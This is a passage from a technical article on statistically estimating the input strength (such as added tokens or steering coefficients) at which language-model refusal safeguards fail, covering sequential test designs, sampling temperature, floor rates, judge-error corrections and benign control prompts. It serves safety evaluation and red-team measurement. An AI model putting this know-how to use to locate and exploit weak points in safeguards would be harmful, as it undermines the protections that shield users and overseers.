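Overlap alone does not guarantee that the fitted curve rises. If the failures occurred at lower strengths on average than the refusals, the best-fitting curve slopes downward, which suggests either too few trials or a true response curve that falls.

### Fisher information and the best two strengths

Once a fit exists, the tester can calculate where another trial would help most. Fisher information measures how sharply the likelihood peaks, on average, around the true values, and more information means a smaller standard error. For one trial on a probit curve, the information about μ is w(z)/σ² and the information about σ is z²w(z)/σ², where

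w(z) = φ(z)² / (Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z)))

The table gives both amounts, in units of 1/σ², for the first section's model A, which has a median of 60 and a spread of 20.

| Input strength | Failure rate | Information about the median | Information about the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 0.64 | 0 |
| 40 or 80 | 16% or 84% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 37 or 83 | 13% or 87% | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| 28.5 or 91.5 | 6% or 94% | 0.25 | 0.61 |
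| 20 or 100 | 2% or 98% | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| 0 or 120 | 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.01 | 0.13 |

Trials at the median give the most information about the median, μ, but none about the spread, σ. A D-optimal design compromises between the two by using the strengths that maximise the determinant of the information matrix, a two-by-two table of the information about both parameters and their interaction. A larger determinant corresponds to a smaller joint confidence region for μ and σ.

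If half of the trials are at μ + zσ and half at μ − zσ, the determinant is proportional to (z w(z))². On a probit curve this is largest at z = 1.138, where the failure rates are 12.8 and 87.2 percent. On a logit curve, with z = θ(x − μ), w(z) is M(1 − M) and the determinant is largest at z = 1.543, so the two best strengths are those with failure rates of 17.6 and 82.4 percent.

For model A, the probit pair is 37 and 83. Splitting 100 trials between these strengths gives standard errors of about 3.2 for the median and 2.8 for the spread. Running all 100 at the median would lower the median's standard error to 2.5 but leave the spread unknown.

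A tester who needs only one threshold can instead maximise the information about x_p, an approach called c-optimality. According to Neyer, if the curve is probit, the best strength for any p between about 5.8 and 94.2 percent is x_p itself. For model A's 10 percent threshold, 100 trials there would give a standard error of 3.4, compared with 4.8 for the D-optimal pair. Outside that range, the best strengths are those with failure rates of about 6 and 94 percent, and the tester relies on the assumed shape of the curve to extrapolate to x_p.

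All these strengths depend on μ and σ, which the tester is trying to find. Modern designs therefore begin with a search that needs only rough guesses of both, continue it until the verdicts overlap, and then refit the curve after every trial.

### Neyer's design

Neyer published his design in 1994. The tester supplies a lower and an upper guess for the median and a guess σ_g for the spread. The design then has four stages:

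1. Start midway between the two guesses for the median. If the verdicts are all refusals, move up, and if they are all failures, move down, with distances that soon double at each trial. Stop when both verdicts have occurred.
2. Test the middle of the gap between the highest refusal and the lowest failure, and repeat until the gap is no wider than σ_g.
3. Test the strength that would be D-optimal if the median were in the middle of the gap and the spread were σ_g. If the verdicts still do not overlap, multiply σ_g by 0.8 and go back to stage 2.
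4. Fit a probit curve to all the trials and run the next one at the strength that most increases the determinant. Repeat this until the trials run out.

Roediger reproduces Neyer's published example, which used guesses of 0.6 and 1.4 for the median and 0.1 for the spread. R again stands for a refusal and F for a failure.

| Stage | Strengths and verdicts |
|---|---|
| 1. Find both verdicts | 1.0R 1.2R 1.4R 1.8R 2.6R 4.2F |
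| 2. Halve the gap | 3.4R 3.8R 4.0R 4.1R |
| 3. Make the verdicts overlap | 4.28R |
| 4. D-optimal trials | 4.52R 5.55F 5.24R 6.37F 6.08R 7.38F 7.09F 6.89F 6.74F |

The guessed range was far too low, but doubling the distance reached a failure in six trials. That failure, at 4.2, was probably a fluke, since the next four refusals after the overlap search began were at 4.28, 4.52, 5.24 and 6.08. The halving stage had therefore narrowed the search to the wrong region. The D-optimal stage corrected this by moving the trials to higher strengths. A tester who stopped after eleven trials would have missed this correction.

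### The three phases of 3pod

Wu and Tian published 3pod (three-phase optimal design) in 2014. It adds a final phase for testers who want one particular threshold. Wu summarises the phases as search, estimate and approximate.

The search begins with two trials, a quarter and three quarters of the way through the guessed range, which should be at least 6σ_g wide. If the safeguard refuses in both, the tester goes above the range in steps of 1.5σ_g until it fails. If it fails in both, the tester goes below the range in steps of the same size until it refuses. If it fails at the lower strength and refuses at the higher one, the range was probably too narrow, and the tester runs a trial 3σ_g beyond each end.

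Once the tester has one refusal at a lower strength than one failure, they test at the estimated median until the gap between refusals and failures is narrower than 1.5σ_g, then try strengths 0.3σ_g outside the gap on either side. If neither produces an overlap, σ_g was probably too large, so the tester cuts it by a third and tries again. One or two more trials in the overlapping region complete the search.

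The second phase is the same as Neyer's D-optimal stage. In the third, the tester starts at the fitted value of x_p and applies Joseph's rule. The first two phases provide the starting point and slope that this rule requires.

In Wu and Tian's example, the true median was 10 and the true spread was 1. The guesses were a range of 0 to 22 and a spread of 3. The target was x_0.9, whose true value was 11.28.

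| Phase | Strengths and verdicts |
|---|---|
| Search: find both verdicts | 5.5R 16.5F |
| Search: narrow the gap | 11.0R 13.8F |
| Search: go outside the gap | 10.1R 14.7F 10.4F |
| Search: strengthen the overlap | 11.7F 9.7F |
| Estimate: D-optimal trials | 7.3R 7.8R 8.1R 12.2F 8.5R 11.8F |
| Approximate: Joseph's rule | 15 trials, starting at 11.71, with one refusal |

The overlap came from the failure at 10.4, below the earlier refusal at 11.0. The estimate of x_0.9 was 11.71 after the first two phases and 11.19 after the third, so the last 15 trials reduced the error from 0.43 to 0.09, although a single run could easily have gone worse.

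Neyer compared the two designs in sets of 4,000 simulated runs, mostly of 10 to 30 trials each. 3pod usually reached overlap slightly sooner. But when the guessed range was many spreads away from the true median, 3pod took much longer, because it moves in equal steps while Neyer's design doubles its distances. This matters for an axis such as added tokens, where a tester might not know whether the threshold is closer to 50 or 5,000.

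He also compared several ways of estimating a 10 percent threshold in 40 trials. The table shows each method's typical error, in units of the true spread, when the guess at the spread was right and when it was four times too large.

| Design | Right guess | Guess four times too large |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph's rule throughout | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Neyer's search, then c-optimal trials | 0.33 | 0.36 |
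| Wu's refitting design | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Neyer's design, D-optimal throughout | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 3pod, with the last 15 trials on x_p | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Joseph's rule does best with good starting information and loses most of its advantage without it. The ranking of the other designs may be less reliable than it looks. Neyer sells software that runs his own design, and he copied the figures for 3pod, Wu's design and Joseph's rule from Wu and Tian's paper instead of rerunning them. The simulated curve was also normal, the shape his analysis assumed.

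Wu has sketched a version for two strengths varied together, in which overlap means that no straight line separates the failures from the refusals. In his illustration, the fitted curves followed the early data too closely, and the trials stayed in one small region until he added four more outside it. He describes the procedure as preliminary, but someone varying a single strength could also run an occasional trial away from the strengths chosen using the fit.

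### Psi and QUEST+

Perception researchers developed Bayesian designs for the same task. The tester starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every combination of unknown values before the test, and updates it to a posterior after each verdict. These designs usually describe the curve with four unknowns:

M(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x)

F is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and has its own threshold and slope. The guess rate γ is the lowest value of M(x), and the lapse rate λ is how far its highest value falls short of 1. In a perception test, λ accounts for inattention. For a safeguard, γ corresponds to the floor rate and λ to the share of trials that end in refusal even when the input is very strong.

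The Psi method, which Kontsevich and Tyler published in 1999, estimates the threshold and slope. QUEST+, which Watson published in 2017, can also estimate the lapse rate. Both use a grid of possible values and choose each strength in the same way:

1. For each available strength, use the current probabilities to predict how likely a failure is.
2. Work out what the posterior would be after a failure and after a refusal.
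3. Calculate the entropy of each posterior, a measure of how uncertain it is, and average the two according to how likely each verdict is.
4. Run the next trial at the strength with the lowest average entropy.

The expected information gain is the reduction in entropy:

EIG(x) = H(now) − E[H(after a verdict at x)]

Suppose a tester knows that σ is 20 and thinks the median is equally likely to be 40 or 80, so the entropy is one bit. In a trial at 60, the safeguard fails 84 percent of the time if the median is 40 and 16 percent of the time if it is 80, and the result reduces the entropy by 0.37 bits on average. A trial at 40 reduces it by 0.25 bits and a trial at 20 by only 0.08, because a refusal at 20 is likely in both cases.

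A Bayesian design does not need a separate search for overlap. A prior that excludes a spread of zero gives a usable but very uncertain estimate from the first trial. In the example with refusals at 20 and 40 and failures at 60 and 80, the posterior would still include many curves with a positive spread.

The calculation looks only one trial ahead, so it can miss a strength that would make later trials more useful. *ALINE* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network on simulated tests to choose trials that are useful over the whole run. The tester can also specify which unknowns matter, such as the threshold alone. It is unclear how much looking further ahead helps with a single axis. *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds* (Chopin, Szinte and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which Psi did as well looking one trial ahead as two.

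### Five designs on four kinds of curve

All of these calculations assume a shape for the curve. *Model Based or Model Free?* (Audiffren and Bresciani, 2022) tests what happens when that assumption is wrong by simulating five procedures on logistic, Weibull, beta and Hölder curves. Logistic and Weibull curves are common in perception research. The beta and Hölder curves have unusual shapes, though they still rise with strength.

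The five procedures were Psi, QUEST+, a staircase, a method that fits a Gaussian process, and Dichotomous Optimistic Search (DOS). The Gaussian process allows many shapes of curve, and DOS assumes only that the curve is reasonably smooth near the threshold. The table shows average results for the median threshold after 200 trials, on a strength scale from 0 to 1. The last column is the average distance between the true failure rate at the estimated threshold and the target of 50 percent.

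| Procedure | Bias | Variation between runs | Error in failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOS | 0.018 | 0.053 | 5.3 points |
| Staircase | 0.026 | 0.075 | 8.5 points |
| Gaussian process | 0.044 | 0.058 | 6.5 points |
| QUEST+ | 0.047 | 0.073 | 8.7 points |
| Psi | 0.119 | 0.029 | 14.1 points |

Psi's estimates varied least between runs but had by far the largest bias. The bias was almost the same after 50 trials (0.118), so more data did not correct it. A tester who judged the five procedures by how well repeated runs agreed would have trusted Psi most, although it was the least accurate.

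The averages depend on which curves were tested. Half of Audiffren and Bresciani's curves were deliberately unusual, and they found that the Bayesian methods roughly matched the others when the assumed curve was right. Audiffren also invented DOS, the method that performed best. The comparison covers only estimates of the threshold, and a tester who wants the whole curve has more reason to use a Bayesian method.

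### Curves that rise and then fall

None of those curves went down, but Chopin and colleagues studied curves that rise and then fall, using depth perception as their example. A person sees depth only when the difference between the two eyes' images is between a lower and an upper limit. The researchers simulated tests of 60, 90 and 120 trials with five Bayesian methods and a fixed grid of levels.

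When the methods assumed a rising curve and the curve did rise, the Bayesian methods had median biases below 1 percent. When the curve rose and then fell, every method had a median bias above 4,000 percent, and adding trials hardly helped. In these cases, the tests often classified people with good depth perception as unable to see depth at all. The percentages are so large partly because the thresholds covered a wide range. If the true threshold is 5 and the test reports the maximum of 1,300, the error is 25,900 percent.

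This probably happens because the curve can fit wrong answers at high strengths only with a very high threshold. The Bayesian tests also began with twelve fixed trials that went from strong to weak, so many early trials were on the falling side. A safeguard tester could make the same error with steering coefficients. If garbled outputs count as refusals, the fit may put the threshold beyond the tested range even though the safeguard fails at moderate strengths.

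The remedy was to multiply the rising curve by a factor that stays at 1 up to a certain strength and then falls in a straight line. One extra unknown, k, sets how fast the factor falls, and k = 0 gives the ordinary curve. With this change, every method had a median bias below 5 percent on the curves that fell.

Two variants of Psi, psi-marginal and psi-marg-grid, gave the best results. Both choose trials to reduce uncertainty about the threshold alone, treating the slopes as nuisance parameters, and psi-marg-grid also narrows its grid as the test proceeds. With 120 trials, allowing for a fall did not make these variants perform worse, even if the true curve only rose. With 60 trials, they wrongly reported a measurable threshold for about 4 percent of simulated people who answered at random, up from almost none.

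Bayesian designs look much better in these results than in the earlier comparison, probably because Chopin and colleagues fitted the same family of curves that they had used to simulate the answers. Their remedy works if the tester knows roughly how the curve falls, but it might do worse on a safeguard whose failure rate drops suddenly or rises again.

### Optimal for the assumed curve

Critics object that an optimal design is optimal only for the curve the tester assumed. A D-optimal test with two strengths cannot check that assumption, just as armour tests at two angles cannot reveal a curved boundary. Wu recommended his own design only for thresholds between about 20 and 80 percent, because the common curves diverge in the tails, as the probit and logit fits to model A did.

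A toxicology case study suggests that the problem also arises in practice. In *Failure of Optimal Design Theory?*, Cui, Collins and colleagues (2025) exposed sea urchin embryos to different doses and counted how many developed abnormally. They chose the first doses by expert judgment, then used the results to calculate optimal doses for later experiments. The optimal designs often gave estimates no better than those from conventional, evenly spaced doses.

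They blame practical problems rather than the theory. Regulations and budgets restricted the doses, and the calculated designs were hard to carry out. The sea urchins also changed genetically between experiments, so the calculated doses were optimal for a population that no longer existed. The same problem arises when a provider updates a language model between two stages of a test. If model A's median moved from 60 to 100, the strengths of 37 and 83 would have failure rates of about 0.1 and 20 percent, and the half of the trials run at 37 would be nearly useless. An evenly spaced test from 20 to 100 would still include strengths with failure rates of 16 and 50 percent.

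Cui and colleagues propose a two-stage design that is less sensitive to such errors. The experimenter repeats the first stage several times, fits a curve to each repeat, and chooses second-stage doses that work well across all the fitted curves. The design also adds a control group at zero dose and, where it matters, a high dose to capture lethal effects. For a safeguard, trials at zero strength would show a floor rate, and trials at high strength could detect a falling curve.

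Wu suggests giving less weight to trials far from the threshold when fitting the curve, since the assumed shape is least reliable there. The last phase of 3pod also makes the estimate less dependent on the assumed shape, because its trials concentrate around x_p. Neyer replies that the step sizes in that phase still come from an assumed curve, so the assumption affects a short run even if it would not affect a very long one.

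Testing extra strengths loses some precision if the assumed curve is right. A common rule gives the control group as many trials as each other strength. With two other strengths, the control group gets a third of the trials, which on model A would add almost nothing to the estimates of the median and spread. Adding a third strength at the estimated median instead loses much less precision. Splitting the trials equally between 37, 60 and 83 is only about 10 percent less efficient than the D-optimal pair, and it lets the tester check whether the failure rate at the middle strength matches the assumed curve.

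## Random outputs, judge errors and failures at zero strength

The designs described so far assume that each verdict is correct, and many also assume that M(x) starts near zero and ends near one. Both assumptions are often false in tests on language models. The judge (the person, rule or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure) makes mistakes, and a model may fail even at zero strength. Either problem can shift the measured threshold or leave no threshold to find.

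### Temperature and the response curve

A language model gives every possible next token a score, divides the scores by the temperature T, and turns the results into probabilities. In a simplified, invented case, the first word decides whether the model refuses or complies. If the refusing word scores g points more than the complying one and no other word is likely, the probability of a failure is

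1 / (1 + exp(g/T))

Suppose the gap g falls linearly as strength x increases, with g = 0.1(60 − x). Then M(x) is a logit curve for this one prompt, with a median threshold of 60 and θ = 0.1/T.

| Temperature | x_0.5 | x_0.1 | x_0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60 | 38 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 49 | 37 |
| 0.1 | 60 | 58 | 55 |

Greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token, is the limit as T approaches zero, where the curve becomes a vertical step at 60. A staircase run with greedy decoding would find the median, but the strengths that produce refusals and failures would never overlap. The tester would see only refusals at 38, where users at temperature 1 get a failure one time in ten. Drawing a single output at each strength also hides the curve. At temperature 1 this model fails on 12 percent of trials at strength 40, so a tester who draws one output there will see a refusal 88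 percent of the time.

Real answers depend on many tokens, so their curves may not be this simple. A tester should still use the temperature users will get and report it with the threshold.

Even greedy decoding is not fully repeatable. *The Instability of Safety* gave four small open models 876 harmful prompts and drew five outputs per prompt at each of four temperatures. With greedy decoding, 4.9 to 12.0 percent of prompts got more than one verdict, depending on the model. At temperature 1, the range was 12.6 to 23.6 percent. The differences under greedy decoding probably came partly from rounding in the graphics processors. The judge alone accounted for at least 9 of the 81 prompts that changed verdict on Qwen 2.5 7B.

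These percentages depend on how many outputs the tester draws, so they are not failure rates. A prompt that fails on 5 percent of trials has a 23 percent chance of showing both verdicts in five outputs, and a greater chance in ten. The paper's revised version recommends finding a prompt's majority verdict with one trial under greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

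Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing (APST) is named after tests that use heat or vibration to expose faults in electronics quickly. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on the same 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. A shallow phase collected three outputs per prompt with greedy decoding. The main phase collected 100 outputs per prompt with greedy decoding, 50 at temperature 0.5 and 20 at temperature 0.8, and GPT-4o-mini judged the outputs.

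The paper gives detailed greedy results for two of the models under three definitions of failure. Each row of the table adds a category to the row above.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Also no explicit refusal of a harmful request | 19.5% | 1.7% |
| Also gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% |

Gemma fails about eleven times as often as GPT-OSS under the second definition, but only two and a half times as often under the third. A tester has to choose a definition of failure before looking for a threshold, because these rates could fall at quite different points on a response curve.

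The definition of failure also changes the apparent effect of temperature. GPT-OSS's failure rate under the broadest definition fell from about 8 percent with greedy decoding to about 3 percent at temperature 0.8. Harmful answers and missing refusals made up only 1.7 points of the original 8, so most of the fall must have come from less gibberish, and the safeguard may not have improved.

The paper mainly claims that shallow testing hides these failures. In the shallow phase, Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS 0.989, which makes them look almost equally safe. But sampling three outputs per prompt instead of 100 doesn't change the expected average score. The scoring rule gives a full point for a safe answer and half a point for a missing refusal, so the rates from the main phase imply scores of about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS. With 270 outputs per model, chance is unlikely to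 explain gaps this large, so something else, perhaps the scoring, probably differed between the phases.

Repeated sampling does make the estimate for a single prompt more precise. If the outputs are independent and the true rate is 20 percent, the standard error is 9 percentage points with 20 outputs, 6 with 50 and 4 with 100. The extra cost is modest. By the paper's estimate, generating and judging outputs for 225 prompts costs about $0.06 per model with three outputs per prompt and $0.95 with 50. But repeated outputs may not be fully independent, according to the paper, which would make its error estimates too small. This is a particular concern with greedy decoding, where 100 outputs may be nearly identical.

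### The floor rate and Abbott's correction

APST added nothing to the prompts, so its results are floor rates, the failure rates at zero strength. If Gemma already fails on 19.5 percent of trials at zero strength, a search for the strength at which it fails on 10 percent of trials has no solution on those prompts.

Insecticide researchers have long had this problem, because some insects die during a trial without any poison. Abbott's correction removes those deaths from the count. Suppose that a trial fails if either of two independent things happens. The model fails without any help, with probability f, or the added strength causes a failure, with probability F(x). The observed rate is then

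M(x) = f + (1 − f)F(x)

and solving for F(x) gives

F(x) = (M(x) − f) / (1 − f)

With a floor of 10 percent, the correction reduces an observed failure rate of 55 percent to 50 percent. If the floor and the observed rate are each estimated from 100 trials, the corrected rate has a standard error of 5.8 points, compared with 5.0 before the correction. The correction can change the estimated strength substantially when the target failure rate is low. If F(x) is the curve of model A from the first section (median 60, spread 20) and the floor is 10 percent, the total failure rate reaches 20 percent at a strength of about 36, but the rate due to added strength reaches 20 percent only at about 43.

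A developer deciding whether to release a model needs the threshold based on the total failure rate, because a harmful answer is just as bad for the user if the model would have given it without the added strength. The threshold based on the corrected rate is better for studying the effect of added strength. A tester can also fit f as part of the curve, like the guess rate in the Bayesian designs, but should still run trials at zero strength to estimate it precisely.

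### Text injected into recursive loops

The April 2026 preprint *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* shows how much a floor can matter. In its main experiment, GPT-4o-mini, an older model, continued its own text for 30 steps at temperature 0.8. Halfway through, the experimenter inserted 20 to 400 tokens from the end of a different run. A clustering program sorted the final states into 12 groups by meaning. A run counted as switched if it ended in a different group from a paired run without the inserted text. The experiment did not measure refusal.

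When neither run in a pair had an injection, the two runs still ended in different groups 34.7 percent of the time. The table compares the raw switching rate with two ways of adjusting for this baseline rate. The last column is calculated from the published rates using Abbott's formula. Each dose had 200 runs.

| Tokens injected | Raw switching | Raw rate minus floor | Abbott's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
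| 20 | 41.5% | 6.8 points | 10% |
| 50 | 51.0% | 16.3 points | 25% |
| 80 | 57.5% | 22.8 points | 35% |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27.3 points | 42% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32.3 points | 49% |

The raw rate crosses 50 percent near 40 tokens and levels off near 67 percent. Three methods give ED50 estimates of 36, 41 and 52 tokens, but the 95 percent interval is wide, from 8.5 to 242 tokens, mainly because the prompts came from only five families.

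The estimate of 36 tokens comes from a curve with a fitted floor of 28 percent and plateau of 69 percent. It is the dose at which the switching rate is halfway between those levels, at 48.5 percent. The same curve crosses 50 percent at about 41 tokens. These two definitions of ED50 nearly agree here only because the halfway rate happens to be close to 50 percent. If a safeguard's failure rate started at 5 percent and levelled off at 40 percent, there would still be a halfway dose but no x_0.5, because the rate would never reach 50 percent. A tester who finds an upper plateau should report its height and say which definition they used.

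Whether the injection's own effect reaches 50 percent depends on the correction for failures at zero strength. With simple subtraction, the raw rate must be 84.7 percent, far above any observed rate. With Abbott's formula, it must be only 67.3 percent. The rate at 400 tokens was 67.0 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 60.2 to 73.1, so the data are too imprecise to tell whether the experiment reached the threshold under Abbott's formula.

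Abbott's independence assumption probably does not hold in this experiment. An injection can move a run that would have differed from its partner by chance into the partner's group, whereas a poison cannot revive an insect that would have died anyway. If runs were equally likely to end in either of two groups, the floor would be 50 percent. An injection that sent every run to the first group would also give a switching rate of 50 percent, because half of the partners would be in the second. Abbott's formula would then give an effect of zero, even though the injection had determined where every run ended. The 49 percent figure is therefore not the share of runs that the injection redirected.

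The formula suits refusal better, as long as increasing the strength never turns a failure into a refusal. Garbled outputs that count as refusals would violate that condition.

The tester should also measure the floor in the same experiment as the other rates. In a smaller run of the loop study, off-topic text produced switching rates of 22 to 26 percent. Correcting these rates with the later floor of 34.7 percent would give negative effects.

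The threshold also depended on whether the change had to last. Under two stricter definitions, a run counted only if it moved to a new group immediately after the injection and had not returned by the end. The experimenter tried both definitions with the loop's memory limited to the last 12,000 characters, as in the main experiment, and again with the full history.

| Outcome | 50% threshold, limited memory | 50% threshold, full history |
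|---|---|---|
| Ends in a different group from its partner | About 40 tokens | – |
| Moves at the injection and ends outside its original group | Not reached (36% at 400 tokens) | About 400 tokens |
| Moves at the injection and ends in that same new group | Not reached (16% at 400 tokens) | About 1,500 tokens |

With limited memory, the injected text dropped out of the model's view within 10 to 15 steps, and many runs drifted back. The 1,500-token figure is the least certain. The observed rate was 51 percent at 1,500 tokens (interval 41 to 61) and fell to 32 percent at 2,000. Most of that dip disappeared when the runs continued for another 50 steps, so the dip may depend mainly on when the experimenter stopped the runs.

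Someone testing a safeguard over a long conversation also has to choose what counts as failure. If the model gives one harmful answer and then goes back to refusing, the safeguard may or may not have failed, depending on the definition. The thresholds under the two definitions could differ by a factor of ten or more.

### A judge that makes mistakes

A judge's sensitivity s is the share of real failures that it marks as failures. Its specificity c is the share of real refusals that it marks as refusals. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out how these combine with the true failure rate:

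observed rate = s M(x) + (1 − c)(1 − M(x))

With a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 98 percent, this becomes 0.02 + 0.88 M(x).

| True failure rate | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 6.4% |
| 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 50% | 46.0% |
| 100% | 90.0% |

The observed failure rate is too high when the true rate is below 16.7 percent and too low when it is above. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the general crossing point as (1 − c)/(2 − c − s), where s is the judge's sensitivity and c its specificity. The error has little effect on median thresholds. On model A, a search for the strength at which the observed rate is 50 percent gives about 62 instead of 60.

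A search for an observed rate of 1 percent cannot converge, because the observed rate never falls below 2 percent. In the Robbins-Monro rule, the average move is −a_n(observed rate − 0.01), which is negative at every strength. For model A with the standard step sizes, the average downward drift over the first 100 trials is at least 39 units, although the true 1 percent threshold is only 13.5 units above zero. A staircase that raises the strength only after 69 refusals in a row also drifts down. Even where the safeguard never fails, the judge passes 69 outputs in a row only 25 percent of the time, so the strength falls three times as often as it rises. Both searches end at the bottom of the range, and the tester concludes that the safeguard is far weaker than it is.

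Low sensitivity causes the opposite error. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge of transaction-handling AI agents recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns. If a judge catches 20 percent of failures and raises no false alarms, the observed failure rate cannot exceed 20 percent. A staircase aimed at the median would then climb to the top of the range even if the safeguard failed every time.

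The judge reported no failures in the paper's main batch, and the paper argues that without human labels such a result gives no information about the true failure rate. That is right if the tester does not know the judge's sensitivity. If the sensitivity is known to be 20 percent, a long run with no reported failures would still rule out a high failure rate.

### Correcting for the judge, and what it costs

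Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it with the judge's true-positive rate (its sensitivity) and false-positive rate (1 − c):

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

If the judge catches every failure, its true-positive rate is 1 and this is Abbott's formula, with the false-alarm rate as the floor. A measured floor can include both real failures and false alarms, and someone has to read the outputs marked as failures at zero strength to tell them apart.

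To find the strength with a true failure rate of 1 percent, the tester in the example should aim for an observed rate of 2.88 percent. About 69 percent of the failures reported at that strength will be false alarms.

The tester also has to estimate s and c by comparing the judge with human labels, which adds more uncertainty. Suppose a human has labelled m₁ real failures and m₀ real refusals, and the judge has scored n test outputs. Writing q for the observed rate and r for the corrected one, Lee and colleagues give the variance of r as approximately

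[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − r)² c(1 − c)/m₀ + r² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

The next table applies this to the example, with 1,000 test outputs. The last column assumes 100 human-labelled failures and 100 human-labelled refusals.

| True failure rate | Standard error, perfect judge | Standard error, s and c known exactly | Standard error, s and c estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 points | 1.8 points | 2.6 points |
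| 1% | 0.3 points | 0.6 points | 1.7 points |

At a true rate of 1 percent, the standard error is larger than the rate. More test outputs would barely help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the judge's specificity. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot to decide how to divide the human labels. When failures are rare, most of the labels should go to refusals. With 190 refusals and 10 failures, the standard error in the last cell falls from 1.7 to 1.3 percentage points.

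It may take less work for a person to reread every output that the judge marks as a failure. In 1,000 trials at the true 1 percent threshold, that means about 29 outputs. If the person makes no mistakes, the false alarms disappear and the observed rate is 0.9 M(x), so a search for the strength that produces a low rate has a solution again. Rereading only these outputs does not recover the failures that the judge missed.

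Published error rates for real judges are close to those in the example, at least on easier tasks. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different peer reviews were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, its sensitivity was 87.1 percent and its specificity 96.8 percent. The specificity is based on three errors in 94 pairs, so the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 9 percent, a range too wide to support a search for a 1 percent threshold.

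Judging refusals may be harder. In *The Instability of Safety*, two judge models agreed on 89.1 percent of the outputs that both labelled. For Llama 3.1 8B, replacing one judge with the other raised the share of prompts with mixed verdicts from 27.3 to 32 percent.

Dividing by s + c − 1 also magnifies errors in the observed rate when the judge is poor. If s is 0.6 and c is 0.7, the divisor is 0.3, so any such error more than triples. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the divisor is small. The paper adds that a tester can reuse one set of human labels for several models only if the judge makes the same errors on all of them.

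Estimating a response curve also requires assuming that the judge's error rates stay the same as input strength rises. Stronger inputs may produce longer, vaguer or partly garbled outputs that are harder to judge. If the judge's specificity fell from 98 percent at low strength to 90 percent at high strength, the measured failure rate of a model that never failed would rise from 2 to 10 percent. Testers should therefore have people label outputs from several strengths and check the judge's error rates at each.

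The Rogan-Gladen correction allows for changes in how common failures are. Other methods, such as prediction-powered inference, combine human and judge labels and can be more precise. Lee and colleagues show that these methods can be biased when the share of failures differs between the labelled outputs and the test outputs. In a threshold test, that share changes with the input strength, which is a good reason to prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction.

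### Benign control prompts

A model that refuses every request never fails, so a staircase will climb to the top of the strength range and the tester will report a very high threshold for a useless model. To detect this, the tester needs benign control prompts, which are harmless requests the model should answer.

Perception researchers use catch trials for a similar purpose. If every trial contains a faint signal, a person who always answers "yes" appears to have perfect perception. A catch trial contains no signal, so a "yes" there is a false alarm. *A novel bias-free approach for robust perceptual threshold estimation* (Tarasi, Covelli and colleagues, 2026) compared staircases with and without catch trials. Seventy-four people looked for grey circles on a checkerboard that flashed for a twentieth of a second.

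In the ordinary staircase, every trial contained circles. Their contrast fell after two correct answers and rose after a miss. The new version used blocks of ten trials, five with circles and five without, and calculated

accuracy = (share of circles detected + share of empty boards correctly reported) / 2

The contrast fell if accuracy was above 70 percent and rose if below, with larger steps for very high or very low accuracy. Someone who always answers "yes" scores 50 percent, so the contrast rises. Tarasi and colleagues found that the ordinary methods overestimated thresholds because people differed in how readily they said "yes", while the staircase with catch trials gave reliable thresholds. They estimated the ordinary staircase's threshold by averaging only the last three trials, a crude method that may have made the staircase look noisier than it needed to be.

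For a safeguard, refusing a harmful prompt corresponds to detecting the circles, and refusing a benign one is a false alarm. The following table uses invented numbers to compare two models at 200 added tokens. Its last row is d′, the standard measure of how well an observer separates two kinds of case. It equals Φ⁻¹(refusal rate on harmful prompts) − Φ⁻¹(refusal rate on benign prompts).

| | Model C | Model D |
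|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 50% | 90% |
| Benign prompts refused | 3% | 70% |
| d′ | 1.88 | 0.76 |

Model C has a median threshold of 200 tokens. Model D's is higher because it refuses most harmful requests and most harmless ones, and it is much worse than model C at telling the two apart.

The control prompts should receive the same added strength as the harmful ones, because the added text alone may change how often the model refuses. They should also resemble the harmful prompts in length and topic, because even an overcautious model will answer obviously innocent prompts.

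But safeguard testers should probably not copy the combined accuracy score. Detecting 40 percent of the circles with no false alarms gives 70 percent accuracy, the same as detecting 70 percent with 30 percent false alarms. A safeguard that let through 60 percent of harmful requests could therefore meet the target exactly if it answered every harmless one. It is safer to adjust the staircase using only the harmful prompts, and to report the refusal rate on harmless prompts at zero strength and at the threshold.

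## Thresholds for failure rates of one percent and below

Even very rare failures add up when a model has many users. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. If one message in a million led to a harmful answer, ChatGPT would produce about 2,500 a day.

Statisticians call the threshold for a failure rate of 1 percent or less an extreme quantile. A tester can estimate it by extrapolating from the middle of the response curve, which takes few trials but depends on the curve's assumed shape. The tester can also test near the threshold itself, which takes many trials because almost all of them end in a refusal.

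### Extrapolating from the median

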